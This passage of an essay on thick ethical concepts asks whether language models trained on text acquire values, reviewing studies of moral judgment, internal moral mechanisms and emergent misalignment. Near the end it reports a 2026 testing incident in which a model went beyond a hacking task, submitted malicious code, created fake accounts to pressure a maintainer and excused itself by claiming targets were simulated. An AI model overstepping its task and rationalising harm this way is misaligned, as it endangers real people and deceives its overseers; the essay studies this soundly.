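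The two approaches depend on thick words to a similar extent. A grammar for values can rule out "pro-choice" as a slogan and allow "attend to whether the reply is compassionate", but someone or something still has to judge which replies are compassionate. If McDowell is right, no formal structure stated in neutral terms can do that. A formal structure could, however, provide a fuller record than a long document in ordinary English of which value a system applied and how it ranked that value against others. Such a record would help a developer find out why a model gave harmful advice.

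Anthropic also wants more from Claude than skilled use of ethical words. Askell and colleagues use "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to act on them. They allow Claude to explain what a tarot card means without believing in tarot, provided the context makes this clear, and it could presumably explain what a strict community calls "immodest" in the same way. Neither explanation requires ethical motivation. The familiarity with human concepts that Claude gains from text may help it understand the values in the constitution, but whether it cares about them depends on the rest of its training, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may fall short.

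### What "thick" has come to mean

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how alignment researchers treat values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 later ones that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two of them read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They classified 66% as treating values thinly and only 3% as treating them thickly.

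The figures for thickness are unreliable. Annotators agreed about thickness only 52.8% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.239. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%, and the rate for thickness is the second lowest. Thin treatments probably do predominate in the sample, because the gap between 66% and 3% is so wide. But 3% of 94 papers is only about three, so a few different verdicts could double the figure or reduce it to zero.

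It is also unclear how much the question has to do with Williams. Smart and colleagues counted a treatment of values as thin if it was "entirely instrumental, evaluative and calculative", and as thick if it was descriptive and placed values in a social context. They cite Geertz for this distinction, which is close to his sense of "thick". For Williams, a thick concept is evaluative as well as descriptive. The survey could therefore count a paper about training a model to be honest as thin if the paper ignored the social context, even though Williams gave "lie" as an example of a thick concept.

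Others have used "thick" to name a programme, thick alignment. Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist, gave a keynote called "Thick Alignment" at a 2023 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Some later advocates of thick alignment complain that developers train and test models on thin concepts, and give honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness as examples.

By Williams's two marks, at least "honest" and "helpful" are thick. A car dealer who winds back a car's mileage has been dishonest, whatever anyone feels about him, and the dishonesty of a sales pitch is normally a reason not to make it. Advice that leaves a person further from her goal has not helped her, however warmly the adviser meant it. "Harmless" is a harder case because people count very different things as harm.

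"Preference" is also an awkward example of a thin concept, because saying that Nadia prefers one reply describes Nadia and does not evaluate the reply. The thin evaluative concept is "better", and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem to mean this, since they say that a preference encodes nothing beyond bare "betterness". Edelman and colleagues draw on both the philosophical and the anthropological senses of "thick" and add another, in which plain text is thin because it involves no theory of what values are. The instruction "be kind" is thin in that sense, although "kind" is thick in Williams's sense.

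The complaint about thin alignment is more convincing when applied to what training data record. Someone who picks the more honest of two replies has to apply a thick concept. But a dataset that stores only her choice would contain the same entry if she had picked that reply because it flattered her.

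## Does a model trained on text acquire the values along with the words?

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Nearly everything the model has learned about a word like "cruel" comes from the first stage.

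McDowell's outsider sees which acts people call cruel but has no idea what troubles them about those acts. A language model, by contrast, has never witnessed an act, but it has learned from complaints, apologies, excuses and sermons in which people explain what troubles them. To test whether "cruel" has a value-free definition, an engineer would have to create an artificial outsider by training a model on neutral descriptions of acts, each labelled only "cruel" or "not cruel". Even this might fail, because the person writing the descriptions would probably include the details that seemed morally relevant, such as that a child was crying, and leave out others, such as the colour of her shoes.

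Williams's sympathetic observer, who understands a community's concept without sharing its values, is a better comparison. But she has values of her own, which she sets aside to see things as the community does. A model that has only learned to predict text has no obvious outlook of its own to set aside. It has to continue a duellist's letter, a pacifist's pamphlet and a bully's messages equally well. To predict the bully's next message, it may have to work out which remark would hurt most, and training doesn't reward it for preferring that he send nothing. Text prediction therefore rewards a model for applying "cruel" correctly, and probably for something like understanding the concept's point, but not directly for being guided by the concept.

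The comparison also assumes part of the answer. Williams could stipulate that his observer does not share the community's values, but we have to find out whether a model shares them. Its later training may give it values that it did not get from learning to predict text.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) made an early case, in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, that a large language model grasps morality "in concept" from text alone, before anyone aligns it. On their theory, a concept consists of relations in which one experience picks out another. Fairness, for example, consists partly of its links to impartiality and to standards for judging behaviour. Written text as a whole records many such links, and the model approximates that text. They conclude that alignment removes moral systems from the model until mainly those of the aligners remain. They admit that the written record has gaps, since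 cultures with strong oral traditions may leave little text.

If grasping a concept is a matter of such relations, this argument shows at most that a model can apply moral words and understand their point. It gives no reason to expect the model to be guided by the values those words express. Pock and colleagues hold that these models, unlike people, do not give one context priority over others. A model could represent both the duellist's sense of honour and the pacifist's contempt for it without being guided by either.

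### Do the verdicts depend on the facts?

If a word is world-guided, retelling the same events in the third person should not change whether it applies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether this kind of retelling changes models' verdicts. They collected 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Another model rewrote each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the core conflict.

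Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is within chance variation, since verdicts on 4% to 13% of the posts varied when the models judged the original text three times. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. The format of the request also mattered a lot. On unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The replies mostly offered sympathy and practical advice instead.

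Some of this instability is compatible with knowing how to use moral words. Verdicts changed most often when a model had at first blamed everyone or no one, and least often, 8.9% of the time, when it had blamed only the other person. Competent speakers also disagree about borderline cases, and their verdicts probably also change with how a case is described. These four models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

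"At fault" is a fairly thin verdict, but the models' explanations contain thicker words. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine often gives her severe anxiety. The post ends with him asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed no one. When a rewritten version ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead, three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic", and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive".

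He treats his girlfriend the same way in both versions, so his conduct was paternalistic in both or in neither. One could reply that a man so sure of himself probably pressed her harder than he admits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such added remarks can be evidence, but they regard the models' explanations as rationalisations that depend on the verdict. If they are right, the models sometimes settled on a thin verdict and then supplied thick words to match. Murdoch described the opposite order, in which a person's choices follow from the terms in which she already sees someone.

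A more direct test would use the thick words themselves. One could describe the mountainside surgeon, the judge, the headmaster and the students with their unpopular king, ask a model which of them acted cruelly, and then ask again with each story reworded in several ways. Consistent, correct answers would be good evidence that the model can apply "cruel". To begin testing whether it understands the point of the word, one could change a detail that matters, such as by having the judge add ten years to the robber's sentence because the man yawned in court.

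### Is there a separate mechanism for moral judgement?

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines whether models use the same internal components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words at most, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Some pairs differed morally, others differed in etiquette, prudence, aesthetics or the use of evidence, and a final group involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 met the standard for inclusion. The researchers tested 14 models on these pairs. The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards.

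Each phrase ended in "is" or "is morally", and the score was the probability that the model gave to positive next words, such as "good" and "acceptable", minus the probability of negative ones, such as "bad" and "wrong". The researchers then studied attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair, but replaced the output of one head with its output on the better phrase. The change in the score is that head's effect, *e*. Because some pairs produce larger effects in every head, they converted each effect into a share of the total for that pair:

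share of head *h* on pair *i* = |*e*(*i*,*h*)| / Σ |*e*(*i*,*k*)|, summing over all heads *k*

For each model, Liga and colleagues had already used a separate set of phrases to pick out the ten heads that looked most specifically moral. If those heads were specific to morality, they should carry a larger share for moral wrongs, such as mocking a child, than for breaches of other norms, such as avoiding the host at a party. But disabling them weakened both kinds of verdict by similar amounts. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other norms was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark written by other researchers, disabling the ten heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten random heads removed 1% to 3%.

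The models could still tell the standards apart. For 81% to 92% of prompts ending in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability, among five standards, to the one the annotators had chosen. This information had only a small influence on their verdicts. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers found a direction in the internal activity that corresponded to moral words. In seven of the eight, removing this direction or replacing it with that of another standard weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

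A separabilist might welcome these results. If "cruel" and "rude" each combine a description with the same general evaluation, as Elstein and Hurka's account suggests, one might expect a model to have a common mechanism for the evaluation and separate information about which standard applies. Liga and colleagues take their question from moral psychology, not from the dispute about thick concepts, so this connection is an inference, and it has several problems.

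The experiment measured thin words. An inseparabilist like Kirchin agrees that cruelty and rudeness are both bad, so he too can expect a model to reach the answer "bad" in partly the same way for both. To test his view, researchers would need to trace how a model arrives at "cruel" rather than "rude" or "careless". The phrases were not neutral either. "Mocking" is arguably a thick word itself, and the heads may only pass on an evaluation that the model has already taken from it. The output of the ten heads also contains information about the standard as well as the evaluation. A simple classifier using this output identified which of the five standards a phrase involved with 83% accuracy, though it did equally well with ten random heads.

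The shared mechanism is also broader than a separabilist needs. When the prompt didn't include "morally", the ten heads carried the same share for winning or losing a village raffle as for the non-moral norms, although nobody judges a person's conduct by whether she wins a raffle. The heads may respond to anything good or bad that concerns a person. Finally, separability is a claim about what a concept consists of, and a model might use two steps to process a concept that has no independent parts.

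### When one kind of good distorts another

A shared sense of good and bad can cause mistakes if a model does not distinguish between kinds of goodness. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05, while the correlation in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages.

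Morality had a similar effect on price estimates. The researchers added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation, and asked for the object's economic value. Qwen2.5-7B's answers correlated more strongly with the morality of the action (0.73) than with the real price of the object (0.30 or less). Grammar and price, however, had little influence on the moral ratings.

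Someone who understands the point of "ungrammatical" knows that describing a wicked action doesn't make a sentence ungrammatical. Qwen2.5-7B let morality affect its grammar ratings, although it could usually identify which standard a phrase involved when Liga and colleagues tested it. Grammar was not one of the five standards in that test, but the comparison suggests that a model can name a standard without reliably judging by it.

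Cho and colleagues partly repaired the fault. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to moral value and reversed the activity along it while the model rated grammar. Doing this in the middle layers brought the grammar ratings closer to human ones. The same intervention improved the price ratings. So even when a model confuses two kinds of goodness, they are distinct enough within it that researchers can change one and improve its judgements of the other.

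The overlap was present inside models before and after instruction training, which suggests that they acquire it from text. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from the many uses of the word "good". They did not find the confusion in the behaviour of large closed models, though some smaller commercial models, including GPT-5.4 nano, showed it when judging prices. The confusion may therefore be a fault that developers can overcome rather than a limit on what models can learn from text.

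### From judging to acting

Liga and colleagues also had the models choose between the two phrases of a pair instead of judging them. The phrases were labeled Option A and Option B, and the prompt ended with "I choose Option". The models picked the better option about 90% of the time, though picking a letter is only a weak proxy for conduct. But the ten heads mattered more than every random set of ten in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in 7 for the other norms. In the other models, the components that produce the verdict "wrong" may not be the ones that produce the choice.

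Jan Betley and colleagues studied a larger change in behaviour in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026). They further trained models in one specific kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing unsafe code. According to Cho and colleagues, the models then also did harmful things that this training had not covered, such as giving malicious advice.

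This suggests that whatever had kept the models from giving malicious advice was not very robust. If a course in writing unsafe code were enough to make a programmer malicious, we would doubt that he had ever cared about other people. The result may also be evidence of understanding. Unsafe code and malicious advice have little in common when described in neutral terms, so a model that generalises from one to the other seems to have learned that both are ways of doing harm. Cho and colleagues propose that the effects of the training spread because different kinds of value already lie close together inside the model, though they have not yet tested this. On either reading, a model can have a working grasp of harm and use it either to avoid harm or to cause it. Askell and colleagues had this sort of spread in mind when they preferred explaining values to Claude over training it on narrow rules.

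An incident in July 2026 involved both the judgement and the conduct of one model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as retrieving protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

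Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it recognised, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was notably worse in Mythos 5.

One possible excuse is that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it was really relying on that belief, it was not acting against its own judgement, just as an actor is not if he stabs a colleague with what he takes to be a stage knife. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for the belief were invalid. AISI also found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which makes the excuse less plausible unless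 the model disbelieved what it was told.

People also act against values they hold. A woman who values honesty may lie to her boss about a missed deadline, but we wouldn't conclude that she never cared about honesty. She may tell herself that he would rather not know. A bad excuse like this suggests that honesty still matters to her, because someone indifferent to it would not need one. The model's claim that its targets were simulated might be a similar excuse. But human writing is full of excuses, so a model could learn to produce them even if the harm had no effect on its decision.

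A value can also be outweighed. The model might have treated the harm as a reason not to attack but cared more about finishing its task. If so, making the harm clearer should have made it somewhat less willing to attack, just as the woman would be more reluctant to lie if the lie would cost a colleague his job. Mythos 5 attacked just as often after learning that its target was a real person, which is harder to reconcile with having the value than the attack itself. This evidence comes from only one kind of task. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but those models said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they gave more weight to the harm or were better at recognizing a test.
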